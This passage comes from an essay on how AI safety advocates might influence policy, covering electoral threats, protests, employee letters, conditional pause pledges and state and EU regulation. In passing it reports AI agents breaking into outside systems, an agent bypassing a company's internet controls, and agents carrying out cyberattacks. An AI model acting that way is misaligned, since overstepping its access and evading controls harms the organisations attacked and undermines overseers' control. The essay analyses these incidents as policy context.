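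A statewide initiative could reach developers more directly, as the RAISE Act does in New York, unless Congress overrode it. But voters can only accept or reject a fixed text, so its drafters have to get details such as the definition of an advanced model right before they collect signatures. In a legislature, experts can point out a mistake and a committee can correct it before the vote.

Amenta and Young also expect initiatives to make challengers organise around specific legislative plans, which produces more fragmented movements that each focus on one issue. The Townsend movement did better in western states that allowed initiatives, but in California it had to compete with other groups' pension plans. The data center campaigns may fragment in the same way, since residents have objected to power demand, noise, water use and the loss of farmland. A group that formed to pass a 25-megawatt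 cap in one town may see no reason to continue once the cap is law.

Wealthy groups can use ballot initiatives as well as disadvantaged ones, so Amenta and Young disagree with scholars who think initiatives encourage disadvantaged groups in particular to mobilise. Real-estate interests, for example, orchestrated California's Proposition 13, which cut taxes. An AI company could likewise sponsor a weak safety law to head off a stronger one, and many voters would struggle to tell the two apart.

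### Do electoral threats make the issue partisan?

One objection to electoral threats is that they could turn an issue with supporters in both parties into a Democratic cause. If safety groups mostly attack Republicans, Republican legislators will expect attacks however they vote and have no reason to cooperate. Rouhandeh found that groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans in the 2026 cycle and less than $1 million attacking Democrats.

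This could be harmful very soon, because Senate Democrats need Republican votes to pass most bills. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, made the same point after the election when he urged supporters of regulation to build a broad coalition. He is right about the votes, though he has an obvious interest in discouraging attacks on his network's allies.

Advocates can reply that they need not choose their targets by party. Guardrails Alliance announced in October that it would oppose industry-backed Democrats as well as Republicans in competitive districts (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). It spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, who lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres. Public First supported Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. Amenta and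 colleagues note that American movements have historically avoided strict party alignment because it would limit their membership.

Safety groups are also not the main cause of the partisan divide. Trump tied his economic programme to the AI industry, and Rouhandeh's ratings of members of Congress show a wide party gap on data centers but largely mixed positions on AI overall. Voters are less divided than legislators on data centers. Capital B reports that even most Republicans oppose new ones in their own communities.

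A more radical reply is that a movement can benefit from aligning with a party, as labour and civil rights groups did with the Democrats and the Christian Right did with the Republicans. But those movements could offer a party large blocs of voters and wait for it to win full control of government. AI safety advocates have no such bloc, and they want laws passed while a Republican president can veto them.

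The objection is therefore strongest against a campaign that only attacks. Republicans would have more reason to listen if advocates also spent money to protect Republicans who vote for AI safety bills, especially in primaries, where advocates could do so without opposing a Democrat.

### Can the industry outspend any threat?

Technology investors have far more money than any advocacy group, so they could in principle protect every legislator whom advocates threaten. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the 2026 elections, though not mainly on AI.

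The results give advocates some reason for optimism. The industry and its allies lost nearly all of the local data center votes, even though Data Center Resistance estimates that they outspent citizens' campaigns by about 100 to 1. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending.

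However, the 2026 elections do not show that money has no effect. Much of the technology money went to Republicans in a very bad year for them. The Straits Times notes that Democrats in several competitive Senate races raised and spent more than their opponents.

The industry also needs fewer allies than its critics do, because a few well-placed ones are enough to keep a bill below 60 votes in the Senate or weaken its text. Voters may notice a senator welcoming a huge data center to their town, but very few will notice her narrowing the definition of a reportable incident. Donors will notice, so their money probably has the most influence on the provisions that matter most to AI safety advocates and least to everyone else. Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million left and intends to spend again in 2028.

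Raising more money only partly solves advocates' problem, since some of their largest donors also come from the AI industry. A movement that relied on donations from people at Anthropic would find it hard to campaign for a rule that Anthropic opposed. Voters who care about the details of a bill would be a more independent source of pressure, but there are not yet many.

### Signs that a threat is working

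The best time to judge an electoral threat is before the election, because its purpose is to change what officials do and the election result has many other causes. The strongest sign that a threat has worked is a changed vote on a bill or amendment. Sponsoring a bill is weaker evidence, and a public statement is weaker still because it is easier to abandon.

Any of these could also happen for other reasons, so advocates should record each target's position before the campaign begins and track similar legislators whom nobody is threatening. Suppose six of ten targets sponsor an audit bill by October. If five of ten comparison legislators have done so too, a recent accident or a change in public opinion probably moved both groups. If only one has, the threat is a more likely cause. It is also a good sign if a target's staff ask what the movement would accept in return for staying out of the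 race.

Some officials and donors changed their behaviour before the 2026 vote. Donalds supported state AI rules against the interests of a group that had spent millions on him. That makes his support more convincing than an ordinary campaign promise, though the general mood in Florida could explain it just as well as any threat could. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, distanced himself from the network in mid-October. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general elections and still had $34 million available. These retreats suggest that the industry's threat was weakening, but they are not evidence that legislators had begun to fear AI safety advocates.

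Congress passed no broad law on the safety of advanced AI models before the election, so there were few votes in Congress for electoral pressure to change. The revised FRONTIER Act may be a better test in 2027. If electoral pressure is working, Republicans who face close races in 2028 should be more willing to sponsor the bill than Republicans with similar records in safe seats.

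## Pressing AI companies instead of officials

A movement too small to threaten legislators may still be able to pressure the companies those legislators listen to. Strikes, boycotts and protests raise a company's costs until it would rather meet some of the movement's demands. The company then drops its opposition to a reform, or asks the government to impose the same terms on its competitors, and officials meet less resistance when they act.

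In Luders's terms, pressing companies lowers C, the official's cost of conceding. A senator who would have lost a major donor by voting for compulsory audits can vote for them without that loss once the donor stops objecting. The movement needs a way to hurt the donor, but it doesn't need votes in her state.

### The evidence for the indirect route

Young and Schwartz (2014) argue in *A Neglected Mechanism of Social Movement Political Influence* that a movement can target corporations and other institutions that have unelected leaders and oppose the reform it wants. The article, published in *Mobilization*, presents five cases where mass pressure on such institutions contributed to a change in policy. Most research assumes instead that a movement should press the elected politicians who make the law.

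The same authors' policy brief, *Why Targeting Corporations and Government Institutions Can be More Effective*, describes the fight for union recognition in the 1930s, the civil rights movement, and the US withdrawals from Vietnam and Iraq. Their magazine article *A Winning Strategy for the Left*, which ZNetwork reprinted, gives more detail.

Congress passed the National Labor Relations Act, or Wagner Act, in 1935 to protect private-sector unions. Most corporate leaders opposed it, and for two years nobody enforced it. Workers held nearly 9,000 strikes between 1935 and 1937. In the car industry, rival factions of one union took turns stopping work, which cut output so badly that manufacturers turned to the new National Labor Relations Board to restore order. They now saw officially recognised unions as a lesser evil than continual strikes.

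Civil rights campaigners in Albany, Georgia, concentrated on the local government in 1961–62 and failed. Martin Luther King Jr concluded that they should have targeted businesses, because "the political power structure listens to the economic power structure". Campaigners in Birmingham followed that advice in 1963 and ended segregation downtown.

In the two wars, the US military was the institution under pressure. Young and Schwartz argue that disobedience among soldiers led many commanders to accept withdrawal from Vietnam before Congress acted.

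Arizona is an example of the last step, in which companies press the legislature. Boycotts followed the state's 2010 immigration law, and in March 2011 dozens of executives wrote to legislators that their companies were losing contracts and sales. Within a week the Republican-controlled legislature rejected five more immigration bills.

A company that protest has forced to meet a higher standard may want a law that holds its competitors to the same standard, because otherwise they can undercut it. Young and Schwartz see this motive behind some companies' support for the Meat Inspection Act of 1891 and the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906.

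All this challenges Amenta's theory, which centres on officials. Schwartz and Young think that the party in power, a central factor in his account, mattered much less in the 1930s and 1960s than the position of business leaders. They also describe how environmental groups failed during President Barack Obama's first term, when the political context seemed friendly. The groups bargained politely with politicians and a few executives, and a bill to cap carbon emissions passed the House in 2009 but did not pass the Senate. Amenta could reply that the bill was a far-reaching demand with high material stakes, which his theory also predicts would be hard to win.

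The historical cases support a narrower claim than the one Young and Schwartz make. The friendly Congress that passed the Social Security Act also passed the Wagner Act, despite the opposition of most corporate leaders, so a friendly majority was enough to enact it. The strikes helped get companies to comply, but so did the Supreme Court when it upheld the act in April 1937. Young and Schwartz acknowledge that in Vietnam and Iraq, resistance inside those countries strained the U.S. military most, and no domestic movement can plan on that. They also chose cases in which policy changed, so their article cannot show how often pressure on companies fails.

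King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, applied political mediation theory to boycotts. He predicted that much of a boycott's threat to a company would come from media coverage, and that companies would be more likely to concede if their sales or reputation had already declined. By that reasoning, AI developers became better targets after the Hugging Face break-in.

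### Hunger strikes, marches and a boycott

In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. Another activist, Guido Reichstadter, did the same outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Trazzi then organised a series of marches in San Francisco under the name Stop the AI Race.

The march of 21 March 2026 went to Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Stop The AI Race (2026) made one demand on its event page, that every chief executive publicly commit to pausing development of frontier (the most advanced) models if every other lab does the same. Trazzi put attendance at nearly 200. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported dozens of protesters outside Anthropic, where the march began.

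On 11 July marchers took the same demand to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Hindustan Times headline, *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, gives a lower count than Financial Express (2026), which put the crowd at about 400. The two figures may come from different points on the route. In *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*, Trazzi wrote that thirteen groups took part and quoted an estimate that half the participants would come from groups opposed to data centers. Some marchers came because of rents, jobs or the environment rather than catastrophic risk.

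The later protests asked more of governments:

- **17 September.** Dozens marched from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to City Hall, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*. They urged the city to declare an AI emergency, called for a global treaty, and asked employees of both companies to quit. Trazzi's reason for turning to the city was that Amodei and Altman had asked Washington to intervene and Washington had not answered.
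- **20 October.** About two dozen people rallied outside OpenAI, as KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported, as part of a walkout in 50 cities and college campuses. The organiser was Irreplaceable, a nonprofit whose founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and unions. It wanted a freeze on AI development while Congress wrote rules.
- **14 November.** About 150 people gathered outside OpenAI before a meeting between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. They wanted the two leaders to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence, according to an Agence France-Presse report in enikos.gr's *Stop The AI Race*.

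None of this hurt the companies much. The marches of March, July and November took place on Saturdays, when few people are at work, and even 400 marchers are a very weak sanction compared with thousands of strikes. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had responded directly to the July demand when Financial Express reported on it.

A boycott could in principle do more damage. The QuitGPT campaign claims that 1.5 million people have taken action against ChatGPT, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*, but "action" doesn't necessarily mean a lost customer. If 5% of those people cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would lose $18 million a year, which is very little for a company with revenue in the tens of billions.

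### Why the demand is for a conditional pause

The companies' situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). They might all be safer if they slowed down together, but a company that slows alone may lose its position to less cautious rivals. The invented scores below show the problem for two companies, A and B. Each cell gives A's score first, and higher is better.

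| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A and B each score higher by continuing, whatever the other does. Both therefore continue and score 2, although both would prefer the 3 they could get by pausing together. A protester who demands that A pause alone is asking it to accept a score of 0.

A conditional pledge removes that risk. If A promises to pause only when B credibly does, and B refuses, both continue and A still scores 2. If B makes the same promise, both pause and score 3. A loses nothing by promising, so demanding this pledge suits a movement with little power to punish companies that refuse.

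The word "credibly" matters because a company could promise to pause and secretly continue. Suppose inspectors catch a cheating company with probability v, early enough that both companies go back to racing and score 2. If they miss it, the cheating company scores 4. Cheating then scores 4 − 2v on average, while honest pausing scores 3, so honest pausing is better only if v is above one half, and a pledge without inspection would probably not last.

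The conditional demand also makes the movement easier to join. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, wrote that he would have skipped a general march against AI but admired this demand. The pause would apply only to training more capable systems. People could keep using existing ones, and researchers would move to narrower applications and safety work.

The drawback is that one company's refusal releases all the others from their pledges. If each of six developers had an 80% chance of making a credible pledge, and their decisions were independent, the chance of all six doing so would be only about 26%. A chief executive can therefore make the pledge while feeling fairly confident that he will never have to keep it. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper on AI developers, describes a scheme in which dangerous results in safety tests would trigger a joint pause, so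 the companies would at least know in advance what should make them stop.

Some executives have come close to making the promise. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at a conference in Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to a collective pause. Amodei said there that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race. Trazzi does not count such remarks as commitments, and neither executive named a date or a way of checking compliance.

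### The employees' letter

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The statement had 1,134 signatures at first, 267 of them anonymous, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By early August, Willison put the total at 1,324.

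The signatories wanted the option of slowing down later. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes a policy specialist who had talked to many of them and found that they did not want a pause now. They also disagreed with each other. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a Google employee who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

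Many of the companies' leaders supported the letter, so it wasn't simply staff putting pressure on their bosses. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Two outside advocacy nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it.

The letter looks more like the last step of the indirect route, in which companies ask the government to restrain the whole industry. Some critics suspected that large developers wanted rules to keep out smaller competitors, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said that the companies could simply stop. His objection has less force against employees who believe that stopping alone would only give a rival the lead.

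### What the companies did in 2026

On 4 June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. This was before the July march, the letter and the news of the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) recounts that on 27 July Amodei called for mandatory safety testing.

Several companies then restricted their own work. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and in September it paused training of its most capable models again after another agent bypassed its internet controls. Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations during tests, suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks.

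On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the industry's pace and seek global cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match that commitment.

### Did pressure cause any of this?

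The training pauses have an obvious cause other than protest. OpenAI and Anthropic had just discovered that their agents could break into other people's systems, and either company might have paused even without any protests. Altman himself gave the break-in as the reason.

Suppose that after such an accident a company would pause 80% of the time without influence from protest and 85% of the time with it. After seeing a pause, an observer who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should raise the probability that protest mattered from 50% to only about 52%. If a company that had no accident would pause 2% of the time without that influence and 10% of the time with it, a pause would raise the probability from 50% to about 83%. Advocates trying to judge whether protest influences companies should therefore pay most attention to those that make costly concessions without an accident.

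Anthropic called for a pause mechanism in June, about ten weeks after the first march and before the summer's break-ins came to light. The march may have contributed, but Anthropic gave up little by making the call and had its own reason to make it, since it disclosed at the same time that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. Amodei had also been warning about AI for years.

The government was putting pressure on the companies too. Nolan reports that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting new models with few clear rules. Export controls took two Anthropic models out of use for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another. A company under that pressure might ask for national rules simply because it prefers predictable rules to sudden orders. If so, officials influenced the companies, the reverse of the route Young and Schwartz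 describe.

Direct testimony would be better evidence than dates. The Arizona executives told legislators that boycotts were costing them business, which explains why they changed their position. Internal messages or board minutes could provide similar evidence about an AI company if they showed executives changing a plan because they feared resignations, lost customers or another protest.

Comparing companies would also help. In March, marchers visited Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI with the same demand. Anthropic and OpenAI later endorsed the employees' letter, but the blogger Zvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that xAI was conspicuously missing from it. The march alone can hardly explain that difference, and the companies' cultures and leaders probably explain more of it.

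Protest may still have had a slower effect by making talk of a pause more respectable among AI researchers, some of whom joined the July march. Asking the letter's signatories when and why they changed their minds could test this. Many would probably cite the accidents, as state legislators did when they called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

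### Employees have more leverage than marchers

An AI company risks less by ignoring a protester on the street than by ignoring a researcher it would struggle to replace. Employees also know which safety promises their company is keeping, so their warnings attract attention. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described a debate inside OpenAI over how far and how fast development could safely go, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic helped start negotiations in the Senate.

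The best evidence of staff influence is that Brockman dropped his second donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested. No marcher is known to have achieved anything comparable. The employees' protest is also a good example of the mechanism in the 2014 study, because it weakened an opponent's ability to fight regulation without changing any votes in Congress.

A staff letter is only a petition unless the signatories are prepared to act if management refuses. In February 2026, Google and OpenAI employees urged their leaders to join Anthropic in rejecting Pentagon demands, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The demands covered mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human oversight. More than 450 people had signed when Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in solidarity with Anthropic* appeared,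 about half of them anonymously. OpenAI still made a deal with the Pentagon, though Altman later admitted the company had rushed it.

*Pacing the Frontier* also drew signatures from only a modest share of staff. Zvi relays a count, using workforce sizes from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed on the first day, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Senior researchers were more likely to sign, which makes the list more impressive than the percentages. But the signatories were backing a request that their employers supported, so it is hard to infer how many would defy their employers.

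A strike by AI researchers would be a real sanction. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race* outlines a conditional version, in which each researcher agrees to stop advancing AI models for a set number of months if enough colleagues at every frontier lab agree to do the same. Like the marchers' demand, this condition means that no one has to act alone. But a strike would be hard to organise, because researchers own shares in their companies and live in several countries.

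This leverage may not last either. If AI systems take over most AI research, a researchers' strike will disrupt a company less. Employees who want to threaten a strike have a reason to do so early, when many of their colleagues still see no need for a pause.

Street protesters can help by showing sympathetic employees that they aren't alone and giving them a specific demand to raise at work. The September marchers went further and asked employees to quit. A resignation hurts a company most when the person is hard to replace and explains publicly why they left, but it also leaves one fewer worried employee to speak up inside the company.

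### Voluntary concessions do not bind anyone

A company can withdraw a promise when it becomes expensive to keep. In February 2026, a month before the first march, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development if it could not make its models safe enough. OpenAI restarted training after its August pause. Restarting may have been reasonable if OpenAI had fixed the problem, but the company itself decided when the problem was fixed.

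Suppose each of three developers has a 20% chance every year of abandoning a voluntary pledge. After two years, the chance that all three still honour it is about 26%. The figure would be lower if one company's withdrawal encouraged the others to follow, as the prisoner's dilemma suggests.

A concession from one company also doesn't bind its rivals. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed the employees' letter, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". Anthropic cannot make Meta admit outside evaluators. Only a government can, so campaigns that press companies still need officials to act.

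So far that last step has gone badly. Trump dismissed the case for guardrails two days after Amodei's September essay, and the accord he signed later that month was voluntary. Young and Schwartz could answer that the industry was still divided, since Nvidia and Meta wanted AI to be widely available. But if the support of two leading developers is not enough, advocates may have to win over many more companies before the president changes his position, and they have no obvious way to hurt Nvidia.

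Advocates can still use concessions that companies have already made. A developer that already has outside evaluators in its offices would lose relatively little from a law requiring audits, and it would gain if its competitors had to pay for them too. Advocates could ask Anthropic and OpenAI to endorse a particular bill, such as the revised FRONTIER Act, and to lobby the Republican senators whose votes the bill needs. A company that praises regulation in general but tries to weaken each draft still opposes it.

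## Moving to friendlier governments and blocking hostile laws

When federal officials refuse a demand, a movement can take it to a state or foreign government that can also bind AI companies and whose officials already want to act. Political scientists call this venue shopping. The political mediation prescription implies that limited pressure should be enough when officials are already willing. That suits AI safety advocates, who can draft a bill and supply expert witnesses more easily than they can sway votes.

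Events in the states since 2024 also offer a rough test of the claim that limited protest works when officials are friendly. The pension studies supported that claim only weakly.

### More targets, and more places to lose

Some scholars argue that federal systems with divided powers encourage movements because they offer more institutions to approach. Amenta and Young argue that lower-level governments attract movements only if they have real power and differ in how open they are to a demand. Having fifty states to approach would not help a movement if all of them were equally hostile.

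Differences between states can help a movement a great deal. Suppose that each of 12 states has a 15% chance of having officials who would pass an audit law. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one state passes it is 1 − 0.85¹², or about 86%. In practice the chances are correlated, because a single federal threat or industry campaign can discourage many states at once, but the movement still has better odds than if it lobbied only one government.

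Most state policies help only the state's own residents. A generous pension in California, for example, did nothing for an old person in Ohio. But an AI safety rule in California can also protect people in Ohio, because developers usually sell the same models nationwide and many of them are based in California. According to the state's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are there.

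States copy the federal division of powers, so a movement that leaves Washington for a state capital still faces committees, an executive with a veto and courts. Amenta and Young expect such divisions to push movements towards preventing new policies. Since 2025, AI safety advocates have had to get laws passed in the states and also stop Congress from cancelling them.

### Going abroad when blocked at home

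The political scientist Kathryn Sikkink studies activists who seek help outside their own country. *Patterns of Dynamic Multilevel Governance and the Insider-Outsider Coalition* (Sikkink 2005) sorts campaigns by how open domestic and international institutions are to them on a given issue.

| | International institutions closed | International institutions open |
|---|---|---|
| **Domestic institutions closed** | Little activism, and little chance of success | "Boomerang": activists seek foreign allies who press their government from above |
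| **Domestic institutions open** | Activists defend gains at home against decisions made abroad | Activists work mainly at home and keep international action in reserve |

The arrest of Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, is her main example of a boomerang. An amnesty law stopped Chilean courts from trying past human rights abuses, even after the country became a democracy. Activists took a case to a Spanish court that could hear international crimes, and in 1998 British police arrested Pinochet in London. Britain eventually let him go home for health and political reasons, but the case abroad helped open Chile's own courts to victims. While he was in detention, Chile's Supreme Court ruled that past disappearances were continuing crimes, which the amnesty did not cover, and victims could reopen hundreds of cases.

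Sikkink sees the same pattern inside federal countries. Civil rights activists in the American South could not defeat local segregationists, so they provoked the federal government into intervening. AI safety advocates are now moving in the other direction, from Washington to the states, hoping that state laws will eventually change federal policy.

A true boomerang would be harder for them. Chile, Spain and Britain had all ratified a treaty against torture that gave foreign courts jurisdiction, but no comparable treaty lets a foreign court judge how an American company trains its models. The defensive campaign in the bottom left of the table is a closer parallel. Sikkink's examples there are activists who feared that the World Trade Organization would overturn environmental and labour laws they had won at home. Advocates who win state AI laws are in much the same position, except that Congress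 is the distant body that could overturn those laws.

### What advocates won in friendly states

California and New York, both under Democratic control, have considered the best-known bills on frontier AI.

| Bill | Governor's stance | Main pressure for it | Result | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Wanted some regulation, but not this bill | Lobbying and public endorsements | Vetoed by Gavin Newsom | – |
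| SB 53, California, 2025 | Had asked experts for recommendations | Lobbying, the experts' report and Anthropic's endorsement | Signed | Compulsory audits and a duty to be able to shut models down |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Wanted a version closer to California's | Lobbying, with industry pressing for a weaker bill | Signed after Kathy Hochul negotiated changes | A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
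| SB 813, California, 2026 | Wanted to respond to AI incidents | Public alarm, on top of lobbying | Signed | Any duty to have an audit |

SB 1047 was the most demanding bill. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), it would have required developers of advanced models to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and to have a way to turn those models off. Developers could have been liable if their models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety.

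SB 53, also by Scott Wiener, was much milder. It requires certain developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Legislators removed a provision for outside audits before the final vote.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with large majorities. Governor Hochul signed it that December, after months of negotiations that brought it close to SB 53. The final version dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fine for a repeat violation from $30 million to $3 million. Supporters did gain a new state office to oversee developers.

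SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, set standards for AI auditors but don't require developers to hire one. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the incentive is legal protection. If someone sues a company over harm from its model, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Courts haven't yet decided what that phrase means, so companies can't know how much an audit would protect them.

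Illinois, which Democrats also control, has a frontier safety law, SB 315. Three Democratic-controlled states have such laws, which fits the prediction that limited pressure works on friendly officials. But that pressure won mostly disclosure and reporting requirements, and legislators or governors removed several of the provisions that would have cost companies the most.

Party control is only part of the explanation, as Colorado shows. In May 2026, its Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed a weaker replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued and before any court had ruled. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements.

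### Friendly legislators and a reluctant governor

California's legislators were friendly in 2024, but they could not enact SB 1047 because Governor Newsom vetoed it. They could have overridden him with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but the legislature has not overridden any governor's veto in more than four decades.

Newsom was open to regulating AI. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom 2024), he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did nothing. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security".

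That complaint doesn't explain his later decision very well, because SB 53 also singles out models by the computing power used to train them. He more likely signed the bill because it required less of companies. He could also present it as the work of his own experts, whose report came out in June 2025.

A simple model of veto bargaining shows how much a reluctant governor matters. Put each bill on a scale of strictness, where 0 means no law. Let s be the strictness of the bill and g the strictness the governor would choose himself. If he dislikes a bill that is too strict as much as one that is equally too weak, he prefers signing to having no law when s − g < g, or:

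s < 2g

A governor with g = 3 will sign a bill of strictness 5 but veto one of strictness 8. Legislators who want a strictness of 8 should therefore send him a bill just under 6. If an accident raises g to 5, he will sign the bill of strictness 8.

The model leaves out the possibility of another bill next year. A governor may veto even a bill he could accept if he expects legislators to return with one closer to his preference. Legislators did return with such a bill after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Trying again also benefited the advocates. In the press release *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's backers, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, promised to continue working on legislation, and they got a law a year later.

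By September 2026, Newsom had ordered state agencies to recommend outside evaluations of AI models and a "kill switch" for emergencies, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, attributes his change of position to public alarm over the summer's incidents with AI agents. He could not run for governor again, so Californians could not threaten to vote him out. But he is a likely presidential candidate in 2028, so he had reason to care what Democrats in other states thought.

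None of this required a movement to threaten him. But advocates probably influenced his proposal, because SB 1047 had already made the shutdown requirement familiar when he needed a response. A defeated bill can be useful in this way if officials later look for ideas.

The agencies' recommendations, released on 18 November, include compulsory independent testing and state powers to order an immediate shutdown and to cap the use of AI to build more capable AI, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The experts also suggested that state officials assign auditors to companies. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates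 AI models, who told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they examine.

These are still only proposals, and Newsom gives up little by making them because he is about to leave office. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign them. Advocates should find out early which recommendations he would accept.

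### Utah and the reach of the White House

Utah, where Republicans hold power, is the most useful comparison with these Democratic states. In 2026 Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who used to work at Google, proposed HB 286. The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days, and it would have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

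The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. Then, on 12 February, the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

The letter was not necessarily decisive, since state legislators may have had other doubts about the bill. But it shows why a state can be less independent than it looks. Although the White House could not veto a Utah law, it could make supporting one awkward for members of the president's party. A similar letter to Democrats in California might even have helped the bill's sponsors.

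Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in his party's June primary, 69.5% to 30.5%. Voters may have had many reasons for choosing him, but opposing the White House on AI evidently did not stop him from winning. He plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

More states may now be open to such bills. Lau and colleagues report that in November Democrats took full control of six more state governments and gained the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. An attorney general can sue a company under existing law without waiting for a legislature or a governor, as California's Rob Bonta did in November when he sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents.

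Advocates can start with party control when choosing among these states, but they also need a governor who would sign the bill, an agency that could enforce it, and enough of the AI industry's offices or customers that companies could not easily ignore the state.

### What the EU and the UK can deliver

The European Union has given its officials much stronger powers than any US state has. Under its AI Act of 2024, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce those duties by demanding information, evaluating a model itself, requiring a developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and imposing fines of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5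 billion, 500 times the largest fine in New York's law.

American advocates have no votes in Europe, so they could not have won such powers by threatening politicians there. They can help officials who already have the powers use them well, for example by pointing out gaps in a company's risk assessment. This work is limited protest at most, and often just technical advice.

The EU's authority is strongest once a company offers a model to European customers. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, and a developer may use its best systems internally for months before it sells them. EU rules can make a developer more careful about what it releases, but they don't give Europeans much control over when or how fast it trains.

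The British government promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models but has not introduced a frontier AI bill. Its AI Security Institute tests models with developers' cooperation but cannot make a company delay a release. Advocates can take evidence to the institute's specialists and cite the institute's findings in Washington or Sacramento.

### Preemption as the counter-move

Companies that lose in the states can ask the federal government for a law that preempts state laws, which means overriding them or forbidding states to pass them. The federal standard can be a "floor", which lets states have stricter rules, or a "ceiling", which doesn't. A moratorium is harsher than either because it can forbid state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

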